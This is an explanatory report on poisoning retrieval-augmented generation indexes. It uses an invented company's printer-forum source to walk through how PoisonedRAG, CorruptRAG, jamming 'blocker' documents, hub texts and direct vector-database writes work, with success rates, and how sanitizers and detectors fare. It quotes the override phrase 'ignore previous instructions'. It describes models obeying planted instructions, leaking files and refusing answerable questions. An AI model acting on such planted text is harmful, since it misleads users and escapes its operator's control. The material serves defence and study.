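# Poisoned documents in vector databases: investigating a suspect source and removing it

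## How a retrieval system stores and uses documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a document collection. Companies use it so that an assistant can answer from manuals, contracts or support records outside the model's training data, and so that the answers stay current without retraining. The collection is usually stored in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. Anyone who can add text to the collection can influence the answers. Security researchers call exploiting this weakness corpus poisoning. An operator who suspects poisoning must find the responsible passages, work out who supplied them, and remove the passages from the collection.

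The rest of this report uses an invented company as its running example. The company's help assistant draws on 200,000 stored passages, or chunks, from 40 sources, such as product manuals, staff wikis and the ticket system. One source is the support forum of the supplier that makes the company's label printers. The forum contributed 400 chunks, or 0.2% of the total, compared with an average of 5,000 per source. A filter that screens text for signs of attack keeps flagging text from this forum. Interpreting those alarms requires knowing what happens to a forum thread between the download and the assistant's answer.

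### From forum thread to stored vector

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the process into an indexing phase, which runs in advance, and a generation phase, which runs when someone asks a question. During indexing, a loader first downloads the thread, then a parser extracts its text. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the screen. *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of white text on a white background, which a reader misses but the parser still extracts.

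A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, which are typically 100 to 1,000 tokens long according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). Tokens are the words or word fragments that language models process. Some splitters cut at section headings. Others cut at a fixed length and let neighbouring chunks overlap a little, so that a sentence near the border keeps some of its context. In a forum thread, a question, a wrong answer and the reply that corrects it can end up in three different chunks, and the search step may not fetch all three.

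Next, an embedding model converts each chunk separately into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Texts on similar subjects have vectors that lie close together. The database stores each vector with the chunk's text and some metadata. In the experiments in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the metadata include the source document and the chunk's position in it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) model a defended system and assume that ingestion also binds every document to a source identifier.

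Real systems do not always record that much. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Ask Astro, an open-source help assistant for users of the workflow tool Apache Airflow. Code in Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* shows that the assistant stored a link to each GitHub discussion, the address of the project's discussion list and the text. The author's name appeared only as a line inside the text. An investigator could have learned from the other fields where a passage came from, but not who wrote it.

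The index holds copies, so an edit or a deletion on the forum has no effect on the assistant until the index is synchronised with the forum. Amazon's service keeps a separate table of chunk metadata and uses it to work out what to insert, update or delete at the next synchronisation. At the time of the audit, Ask Astro had no check for deleted material.

### Retrieval and the answer

When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the question's vector *q* and a chunk's vector *c*:

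$$s(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The system then takes the *k* chunks with the highest scores out of the whole collection *C*:

$$R_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq C,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{c\in S}s(q,c)$$

In this toy example, each vector has two invented numbers (real embeddings have hundreds or thousands). The question "How do I reset the password on a label printer?" has the vector (0.6, 0.8).

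| Chunk | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "To reset the printer password, hold the power button for ten seconds." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| B: "The printer asks for its password after every restart." | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 |
| C: "Invoices go out on the first working day of the month." | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.576 − 0.224 ≈ 0.35 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. With *k* = 2, the system fetches A and B but not C. Neither formula has a term for truth, age or authorship. If someone posted a fourth text whose vector was closer to the question than B's, it would take B's place even if its claims were false.

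The system pastes the fetched chunks into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The template can be as plain as the one in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking* (*k* = 5), which consists of a request to answer from the following context, the chunks one after another, and the question. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the last step as *O* = LLM(*R*, *q*), where the output *O* depends on the retrieved set *R* and the query *q*.

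Deployed assistants often add more steps between the question and the answer. Ask Astro first had a model reword the question in two ways, then searched with the rewordings. A second model reordered the results by relevance, and the system dropped any that another model judged irrelevant. These steps all select for relevance, so they can let through a poisoned passage about printer passwords when a user asks about printer passwords.

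### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

The finished prompt is a single text. In the notation of *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), it is *P* = Combine(*T*, *C*, *f*(*I*)), where *T* is the template, *C* now stands for the retrieved content, *I* is the user's request and *f*(*I*) is the instruction that the application builds from it. The model receives *P* and can distinguish its parts only from the text.

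In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem, SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into an input such as the name field of a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input in a form that the database engine never executes. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and the company's instructions, the customer's question and the forum post all reach it as tokens.

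Developers use role tags to label text in a chat model's input as system instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool, and training teaches the model to rank instructions in that order. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes this ranking as a training objective and an expectation about behaviour that the architecture does not guarantee. An earlier study, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating instructions from data. Better prompts and fine-tuning did not produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful.

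In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags affect a model's internal representation of where text came from. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to recognise which role tag enclosed a neutral piece of web text. They then took 200 real conversations, wrapped the users' messages in the tag for tool output and applied the probes. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, which shows that the style of the text outweighed its tag.

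In another test, of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% for the attempts that the model internally represented least as user text and 70% for those it represented most as user text. Models don't obey every command, and in the same paper ordinary injections succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time against most models, with one outlier at 26%. But models don't resist injections reliably, because the outcome depends on the wording, which the attacker chooses.

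Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker with no access to the AI system writes an instruction into content that the system will later process, and the model treats it as an order. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI tool to approve the candidate. In direct prompt injection, the instruction comes from the person typing into the system.

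An injected instruction can be present and still fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats the presence of an injected instruction and the success of the attack as distinct events, so an alarm from a detector trained to recognize injected instructions does not show that the attack succeeded. A poisoned passage also need not contain any instruction, because a false statement in the right place can be enough.

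### Who can write to the index

The company decides which sources to load. Other people decide what those sources contain.

| Route into the index | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Crawled websites and forums | The site's owner, anyone the site allows to post, anyone who breaks into it |
| Shared drives | Every employee or contractor with write access |
| Support tickets | Customers, and often anyone who can send an email |
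| User uploads | Any user, if the operator indexes what users upload |
| Staff documents | The employees who write them, and anyone who takes over their accounts |

Ask Astro used several of these routes. It loaded official documentation, the vendor's blog, GitHub discussions, question threads from the programming site Stack Overflow and user-submitted source code. Trail of Bits found that it gave the community material the same authority as the official documentation. The only exception was Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, which it skipped.

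AWS advises operators to load only trusted sources whenever possible, which is sound advice but often can't be followed. As the auditors point out, people want these systems to search websites, comments and uploaded files, so operators deliberately index untrusted text. The invented company loaded the printer forum because customers ask about faults that only the forum discusses.

### Two places for a sanitizer

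A sanitizer is a filter that inspects text and flags, strips or blocks anything that looks like an attack. It can run at ingestion, before text enters the index, or at retrieval, after the search and before the retrieved text is added to the prompt.

At ingestion, the sanitizer can examine the original file, including its formatting, and every chunk produced from it. This allows checks that are impossible later. For example, AWS describes a check that converts a document to PDF, renders it as an image and extracts the text again by optical character recognition, which removes white text on a white background. Because these checks run only once per document, the operator can use slow ones or a human reviewer. However, the sanitizer cannot check a chunk against the questions it will later help to answer. New filter rules also do not apply to text already in the index unless the operator scans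 the stored chunks again.

A sanitizer that runs at retrieval has access to the question and all the fetched chunks, so it can check whether the passages contradict each other or look suspiciously alike. It also adds processing time to every query. Kumar and Sahaym timed a range of such defences on a desktop processor. Per query, a check for duplicates took less than a millisecond, a filter that measures how improbable the wording is took about half a second, and a check for contradictions between passages took over seven seconds.

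A retrieval sanitizer inspects only the chunks that the search step fetches. Kim and colleagues point out that some parts of a collection are retrieved often, others rarely and some never. In their example, a set of test questions that always retrieves the same three chunks out of 100 tests only 3% of the collection. If a sanitizer has never flagged a chunk, that may be because nobody has asked a question that would fetch it.

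*TriShieldRAG* (2026) proposes a layered defence whose first check runs at ingestion if the index is permanent and otherwise on the retrieved set. It describes the decision as identical either way, with only the timing different. That can be true for a single passage if the verdict depends only on the passage's own text, but not if the check uses the question or compares the passages retrieved for it. Checking only the retrieved set also leaves unchecked any chunks that no query retrieves.

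Research has concentrated on the later position. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 works by the point in the pipeline where each mainly acts. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 cover attacks that start by planting content before retrieval. Only four of the 56 papers on defences cover methods that act mainly on the stored collection, and two of those methods trace a bad answer back to its passages after the event. The counts depend on how the survey's team selected and labelled the papers, but a gap this large would remain even if many papers were relabelled. *CleanBase* (2026) also describes detecting and removing malicious documents before use as largely unexplored.

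For the invented company, the meaning of the printer forum's alarm log depends on where the sanitizer runs. If it runs at ingestion, it checks each chunk once per import, so the number of alarms in one import equals the number of flagged chunks among the 400. If it runs at retrieval, a single post about a common paper jam can set off an alarm every time a customer asks about paper jams, so hundreds of log entries may come from one chunk. An investigator therefore does better to count hits, where a hit is one flagged chunk, however often the system retrieves it.

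## What a poisoned document is and how it works

A hit does not settle whether a chunk is poisoned, so an investigator needs a definition of poisoning. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives one that later attack studies build on. The attacker picks a target question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read it or query the language model.

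An added text *p* has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that *p* must be among the *k* chunks that the system fetches for the target question *q*. The generation condition is that the model must give the target answer *a* when *p* is its only context. If *C* is the clean collection, Γ the set of the attacker's texts and *R<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) the set of chunks fetched from the two combined, the conditions are:

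$$p\in R_k(q),\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(\{p\},q)=a$$

We can extend the toy printer example to show both conditions. Suppose someone posts a text, D, on the invented forum that tells customers to reset the printer password by phoning a fraudster's number. D has the vector (0.28, 0.96), so its score for the password question is 0.168 + 0.768 ≈ 0.94. Chunk A, the correct instruction, scores 0.96 and chunk B scores 0.80. With *k* = 2, the system now fetches A and D instead of A and B, so D meets the retrieval condition. D also meets the generation condition if the model repeats the phone number when given only D. But the real prompt also contains A, and the model may follow A instead.

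An attack that meets both conditions is therefore likely to succeed, but not certain to. Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, which is slightly too strong for the second, because two texts could together mislead a model that neither would mislead alone. The first condition is necessary because a chunk that the system did not fetch for a question cannot have changed the answer.

### One part of the text for each condition

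The two conditions can conflict. A text identical to the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a fluent false article may rank too low for the system to fetch it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text by joining two parts end to end, written *p* = *s* ⊕ *i*. The first part, *s*, is meant to get the text retrieved, and *i* is meant to make the model generate the false answer.

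A language model first drafts *i*, a passage of about 30 words that supports the target answer. If a model that reads only this passage in a test run doesn't give that answer, the drafting model tries again. This took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

The choice of *s* depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box setting the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the component that embeds texts and ranks them. Zou and colleagues then use the target question itself as *s*, since no text resembles a question more closely than the question does. In the white-box setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a publicly available embedding model. The attacker can then search for the wording that brings the whole text closest to the question:

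$$s=\underset{s'}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(q),\,f_T(s'\oplus i)\big)$$

Here *f<sub>Q</sub>* and *f<sub>T</sub>* are the encoders that turn questions and texts into vectors. Both settings are shortcuts towards a single objective, which is to maximise the share of the *M* target questions that get the attacker's answer:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(R_k(q_j),q_j)=a_j\big]$$

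The team tested the attack on three public question-answering collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web passages). For each collection, the team chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts per question. The system fetched five passages for each question. The table gives the percentage of target questions that got the attacker's answer, with the black-box result first and the white-box second.

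| Model in the RAG system | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97 / 97 | 99 / 94 | 91 / 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 89 / 93 |
| GPT-4 | 97 / 99 | 93 / 99 | 92 / 91 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97 / 96 | 98 / 98 | 96 / 92 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95 / 95 | 98 / 97 | 91 / 74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 88 / 96 | 94 / 91 | 89 / 91 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95 / 96 | 97 / 96 | 92 / 93 |
| Vicuna-33B | 91 / 94 | 96 / 95 | 89 / 90 |

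Most attack success rates were around 90% or higher. An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. When people checked the answers by hand, some rates fell a little, for example from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions in the black-box setting. Knowing the retriever helped less than one might expect, because copying the question into the planted texts already got 89 to 100% of them into the top five results.

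Attacks that meet only one of the conditions did much worse. On Natural Questions, with PaLM 2 as the model, the team compared several kinds of planted text:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

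A plain false statement on the right subject can be enough, without any trick to improve its ranking. When the attack used only the false passages, the system retrieved fewer than half of them, yet it gave the attacker's answer to more than two thirds of the target questions. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time.

The headline figures also depend heavily on how many passages the system fetches. With five texts planted and five fetched, the attacker's texts fill almost the whole context, so the model has little other information to use. When the system fetched 50 passages, at most a tenth of them were planted. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA then fell to 41%, which is still high given how little of the context the attacker wrote.

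The planted texts had almost no effect on questions they didn't target. Zou and colleagues asked the Natural Questions system 1,000 other questions. In the black-box setting, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors an assistant with a fixed set of general test questions would probably not notice the planted texts.

### False facts from a single text

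Planting five texts per question takes effort, leaves more to find, and may be more than an attacker needs. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the top five passages for 50 ordinary questions and found that for most questions, fewer than three supported the correct answer. They then limited every attack to one planted text per question. Black-box PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 52 to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset and on which of four GPT models answered.

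The CorruptRAG attack had a success rate of 84 to 98% with one poisoned text. Like PoisonedRAG, it copies the question into the text so that the text is retrieved. The rest of the text mentions the correct answer, describes it as out of date and presents the false answer as the current one. This can lead the model to disregard the genuine passages retrieved with it, however many there are. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a coherent passage so that it also affects related questions.

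Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a defence that adds more correct passages to the context, and it weakened PoisonedRAG much more than the first version of CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% according to the results table, although the accompanying text gives 1%. It cut CorruptRAG's success rate only from 97% to 80%.

Other attacks construct the document differently. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes a single document that matches the intent of the question, contains a complete chain of evidence for the false answer and adds signs of authority suited to the field. A reader would find such a document more orderly than most genuine ones. Because a copied question makes a text easy to filter out, *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) omits the question and mixes the false content with harmless content. The paper reports high average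 success against seven defences. Searching the index for copied questions will therefore find only the cruder attacks.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences under common conditions. It also shows that the attacks were less effective on expanded versions of the test collections, where poisoned documents had to compete with more correct texts about the same questions.

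Findings differ on whether a large collection protects itself. The thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites J. Lin's reproduction of PoisonedRAG, in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Zou and colleagues, however, planted their texts among 21 million Wikipedia passages and still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions targets. A possible explanation, suggested by the benchmark, is that protection depends on the number of good passages about the targeted question. A collection can grow by millions of passages on other subjects without adding any of these.

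This matters for the invented company because it loaded the printer forum to answer customers' questions about faults that only the forum discusses. The other 39 sources have no correct passage about those faults to compete with a false one.

### Embedded instructions

A poisoned text can also carry an indirect prompt injection, but it still has to resemble some question to be retrieved. In Zou and colleagues' tests with PaLM 2, this kind of text succeeded for 62% of the targets on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG had a higher success rate on all three.

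A planted instruction can do more than a false fact can. If the assistant can send messages or open files, the instruction can tell it to do so, and the user may still see an ordinary answer. But instructions look different from reference material, and filters use this difference to detect them. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues on Natural Questions, a detector based on a language model caught 95% of the texts with explicit instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

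### Blocker documents

Some attackers only want to stop the system from answering. A business owner may want an assistant to stop summarising bad reviews, or an employee may want to hide complaints. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming. The attacker plants one "blocker" document that makes the system decline a question it used to answer. The system may say that it lacks information, or that the answer would be harmful or misleading.

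Jamming is hard to notice because assistants often decline questions, and a user cannot fact-check a refusal. In one test, a jammed model was asked how many seasons of the series *Goliath* Amazon had. It replied that the context covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons.

A blocker has two parts, like a PoisonedRAG text. The first is again the question, which put over 97% of blockers among the top five passages. The team tried three ways of producing the second part:

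- An explicit instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse.
- A passage that a second language model writes to make a refusal seem justified.
- A string of 50 tokens that a program improves by trial and error. It swaps one token at a time, queries the system and keeps the version whose response comes closest to a refusal.

The third method jammed between 28 and 73% of the questions that six small and medium-sized open models could otherwise answer. The explicit instruction did better in some settings, jamming up to 90%, and far worse in others. The passages from the second language model usually did worst. Blockers that the program tuned against one of the six models seldom worked on another, with success rates of 0 to 19%. When the team tuned blockers directly against commercial models, they jammed 30% of the questions for GPT-4o-mini, 10% for GPT-4o and 30% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.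 These figures are rough because the test used only ten questions.

Safety training may make the problem worse. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests were easier to jam. They attribute this to the tests partly rewarding reluctance to answer, which jamming exploits.

The trial-and-error method would be easy to notice in many real systems. It took an average of 160 rounds, with 32 new versions in each, so one blocker needed about 5,000 edits and queries. An attacker would also have to wait for the system to index every version, which is impractical if it synchronises once a day. Using an explicit instruction avoids this search.

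### Texts that surface for many questions

The attacks above target chosen questions. Zou and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Zhong and colleagues, that uses strings of meaningless characters that rank highly for questions in general. Creating these strings requires access to the retriever's parameters. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, 97 to 100% of the attack's texts were retrieved, but it produced the chosen answer for 1 to 3% of the questions.

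This attack doesn't meet both conditions, since it has no generation part, but it can still do damage. Each such text that reaches the top *k* displaces a useful passage. Its vector is a hub, a point close to unusually many queries, so this happens even for questions the attacker never thought of. An investigator who looks only for wrong answers could miss the attack, because its main symptom is vaguer or missing answers.

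### What makes poison retrievable

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, examined the retrieval condition separately, without generating answers. They used 623 queries across two small scientific collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). For each query, they added up to five poisoned documents and checked whether any reached the top ten results.

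The first test compared documents that contained only the query with documents that contained the query and an injected instruction. For every query in both collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, a small modern embedding model ranked at least one query-only document in the top ten. With the instruction added, the rate stayed at 100% on SciFact and fell to 98.8% on NFCorpus. The documents ranked highly because they contained the copied query, and the instruction had little or no effect on their ranking.

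With a retriever that combines keyword matching and an older method of comparing meanings, a single poisoned document per query reached the top ten results for every SciFact query and 89% of NFCorpus queries. Adding more poisoned documents mostly pushed genuine ones down the ranking. This effect was measured with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On SciFact, the score fell from 0.465 without poison to 0.328 with one poisoned document per query and 0.183 with five.

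An attacker doesn't need the whole query either. For 162 longer SciFact queries, the team gave the poisoned documents only two of each query's meaningful words, chosen at random. That was about a fifth of those words, but the documents still reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, they did so for 89.5%. An attacker who can guess a question's subject and a few of its likely words therefore has a fair chance of getting a poisoned document retrieved.

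Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that repeat too many of the query's words. Their most lenient threshold rejected a document only if it covered at least 95% of the query's words, with rare words counting for more. Even this stopped the documents with a full copy of the query, as expected, since those contain all of its words. With no attack, the filter reduced ranking quality only from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries are short, and a genuine document on the subject often contains all their words.

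A poisoned document that reaches the top ten may not change the model's answer. For 54.7% of the attacked SciFact queries, the results contained a relevant document as well as the poison. This study left the generation condition open, so it does not show whether the model would have followed the relevant document.

### From test collections to working systems

The success rates above come from conditions that favour the attacker, chiefly because the attacker knows the question word for word. Real users phrase the same question in many ways, but this gives them only limited protection. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions after planting the texts, success on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. In some workplaces the exact wording is also predictable. Shafran and colleagues mention standardised questionnaires and systems with a fixed set of built-in questions.

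The test questions have short factual answers so that a program can score the results. Many questions to a help assistant have long answers, and one false step in a ten-step repair procedure is harder to score. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a poisoned document makes only part of an answer false.

Many working systems also have a reranker, a component that reorders the search results, as the second model in Ask Astro did. Sung and colleagues tested a simple reranker that favours variety, and it didn't reduce the share of queries with poison in the top ten. More elaborate designs do better. Zou and colleagues tested CRAG, which grades the retrieved passages before using them, and Self-RAG, whose model decides when to use them. The black-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% in the basic system to 78% and 77%. An agent that could run several searches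 before answering gave the attacker's answer for 72% of the Natural Questions targets and 52% of the MS-MARCO targets. Learned rerankers, which use a separate model to score each passage against the question, may behave differently.

The models in these studies are also old. PoisonedRAG used models from 2023 and earlier, CorruptRAG used GPT-4o and its predecessors, and the newest models in the 2025 benchmark are from that spring. Newer models probably resist embedded instructions better because developers train them to. It is less clear whether this training helps against false facts. A model that answers from retrieved passages is meant to rely on them, and a passage that only states false facts contains no instruction to resist.

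### Routes into the index

How a text got into the index affects what traces it leaves. The easiest route is a published page. Zou and colleagues mention fake news, malicious websites and Wikipedia edits. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of Wikipedia articles into a collection. The attacker never touches the operator's systems, so the operator's only record is the address from which the loader fetched the page. The site itself may have an edit history or a user name.

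With an upload, the attacker gives the text to the operator, for example as a support ticket, customer review or attached file, so the operator has an account or email address linked to it. The attacker usually can't see the documents that will compete with the text, but the jamming study and PoisonedRAG both show that an attack can work without that knowledge. Some assistants also save notes from conversations and search them later, so a user can plant text by chatting. This is called memory poisoning.

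A compromised account makes the traces misleading. If someone takes over an employee's account and edits the staff wiki, the index shows a trusted source and the name of a real colleague who didn't write the text. An investigator would have to check the login records and how the new text differs from the employee's earlier work, and should be cautious about treating everything else from the account as poisoned.

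An attacker who can write directly to the database bypasses the pipeline and can choose the vector as well as the text, so the text no longer has to resemble any question. *RAGPoison* (2025), by the security firm Snyk, demonstrated this with Qdrant, a vector database whose standard container image runs without authentication. The database held the text of *Alice in Wonderland* as 179 passages, each with a vector of 384 numbers. Snyk surrounded every genuine vector with slightly shifted copies and attached the same hostile instruction to each copy. Almost any query that would have found a genuine passage then found a planted one first.

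This took 1,536 planted points per passage, or 274,944 in total, and about 80 seconds. (The post gives 1,152 points per passage, but four points on each of 384 axes make 1,536, which matches its total.) The attack is crude because it multiplies the size of the index and doesn't cover passages added later. The planted text would bypass a sanitizer at ingestion, but one at retrieval could check it. The instruction worked on Gemini 2.0 but failed on the newer Gemini 2.5, even though the planted text reached the prompt. Snyk's main advice is to require authentication and have the system compute all vectors.

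### Honest errors and other borderline cases

PoisonedRAG's definition includes an attacker who chose the question and the answer. Without that attacker, the two conditions describe any wrong passage that the system retrieves and the model bases its answer on.

An honest error can have the same effect as a poisoned document. Suppose a technician on the example forum confuses two printer models and recommends the wrong reset procedure. The assistant retrieves the post and repeats the mistake. Nobody intended that effect, so the post should be corrected as an error. The text alone may not show whether a false post was deliberate. The false passages that succeeded every time on HotpotQA were a few fluent sentences with no instruction or copied question, much like something a mistaken person would write.

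A satirist writes something false on purpose but expects readers to get the joke. A language model may take it literally. A satirical article is harmless where it first appeared, and an operator who loads it as reference material has made a mistake. The same text becomes poison if somebody copies it into a staff wiki so that the assistant will repeat it.

An outdated manual was correct when the manufacturer wrote it and may still be correct for customers with an old printer, so labeling it with a date and model number is better than deleting it. However, someone who knows that the old procedure leaves the printer open to intruders could upload the manual again for that reason. That would poison the index, even though every sentence in the manual was once true. Reviewers also can't rely on the age stated in a text, since the CorruptRAG attack uses text that describes the correct answer as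 outdated.

Marketing copy is the hardest material to distinguish from a poisoned document. A company that writes product pages for AI assistants wants the system to retrieve them for certain questions and to answer with its product. Zou and colleagues list biased product recommendations among their attacker's aims, so the definition fits such pages almost completely. The structure of the text doesn't separate the two either, because a page of frequently asked questions repeats the customer's question and then answers it, as a black-box PoisonedRAG text does.

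Whether a supplier's page is poisoned depends on whether its claims are true and how open the supplier is about them. An accurate page that is recognisable as advertising is ordinary business, even if its headings copy customers' questions. A page with invented test results, or with text that only a machine will read, is poisoned. One-sided comparisons with no false statements fall in between, and the operator has to decide in advance whether to accept them.

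In all these cases, the operator can withdraw a passage because it leads to bad answers, whatever its author intended. Intent matters when the operator decides how to treat the supplier, but a single passage rarely proves intent.

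## What a single sanitizer hit shows

A sanitizer measures something simple about a chunk, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, and flags the chunk if the result crosses a threshold. It cannot determine the author's intent and usually cannot check facts. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned chunks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless chunks it flags. An investigator looking at a hit needs to know the precision, which is the share of all hits that are poisoned. Precision depends on both rates and on how common poisoned chunks are in the index, so a sanitizer with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false hits if poisoned chunks are rare.

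Sanitizers differ in what they measure and therefore in the poison they can flag:

| What the sanitizer measures | What it can flag | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack phrases | Injected instructions in familiar wording | Reworded instructions, false statements |
| Resemblance to known injections | Most injected instructions | False statements |
| Differences between the visible page and the extracted text | Hidden text of any kind | Poison in plain sight |
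| Improbable wording | Strings of meaningless characters | Fluent text |
| How far a match depends on a few words | Off-topic text with words added to get it retrieved | False statements on the right subject |
| Similarity among the retrieved passages | Several planted texts with one message | A single planted text |
| The model's internal activations | Signs that planted text is steering the answer | Everything, if the operator cannot read the activations |

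### Phrase rules

A phrase rule searches for wording typical of injected instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 such phrases and found 27,860 matches. After the matches were grouped and checked, partly by hand, 12,075 (43%) were confirmed as instructions meant for an AI system. The harmless matches came from pages such as tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

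The share of matches that are real injections is probably lower for a document index. The team counted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page, as a real injection. Headers account for 5,408 of the confirmed cases, but a loader that extracts a page's text normally discards them. Without the header matches, about 30% of matches were real. Of the 999 hosts with at least one match, 285 had a confirmed injection.

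The false-alarm rate was very low. About 10,700 pages had only harmless matches, or roughly nine per million pages searched. The detection rate is unknown because nobody read the pages without a match.

### Trained classifiers and the plain false statement

Developers can train a classifier on examples of attacks or ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. Either method can recognise instructions that no phrase list contains. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic test among the studies here. It ran three detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the paper's precision and detection rates.

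| Detector | Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Classifier trained on known attacks | 5% | about 0.06% | 45.5% |
| PromptArmor | Language model asked for a verdict | 7% | about 0.05% | 58.3% |
| DataSentinel | Language model fine-tuned to react to injections | 87% | about 97% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel flagged harmless résumés at a higher rate than manipulated ones, so a hit was not useful evidence of manipulation, even though its detection rate looks impressive on its own. Its precision was below the 1% that flagging every résumé would have given.

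PromptGuard and PromptArmor rarely raised false alarms but missed over 90% of the manipulated résumés. Most of these résumés contained no instructions. In the larger collection the test résumés came from, 90.5% of the hidden texts were material such as lists of skills, invented work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and only 9.5% gave the screening system an order. The two detectors may therefore have done fairly well on instructions, the kind of text they were built to detect.

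The same gap exists for false facts in a document index. Text D on the invented printer forum is an instruction to customers to reset the password by phoning a fraudster's number. Genuine repair procedures are also instructions to the customer. An injection classifier looks for text that tries to give the model a new task, which D does not do. To flag D, a sanitizer would need access to the correct procedure or a way to recognise the phone number as fraudulent. This explains why the detector mentioned earlier missed most of CorruptRAG's texts.

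### Checks for hidden text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues got better results by comparing what a person sees with what a parser extracts. One of their two detectors first uses rules to search the PDF file for text that is smaller than 4 points, is nearly the same colour as its background, or leaves almost no ink on the rendered page. A language model then judges whether each suspicious excerpt is an attempt at manipulation. The other detector gives the page images and the extracted text to a vision-language model and asks it for differences.

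Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés. The team checked samples of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Real manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100% |
| Rules and language model only | 276 | 100 | 60% |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 48% |
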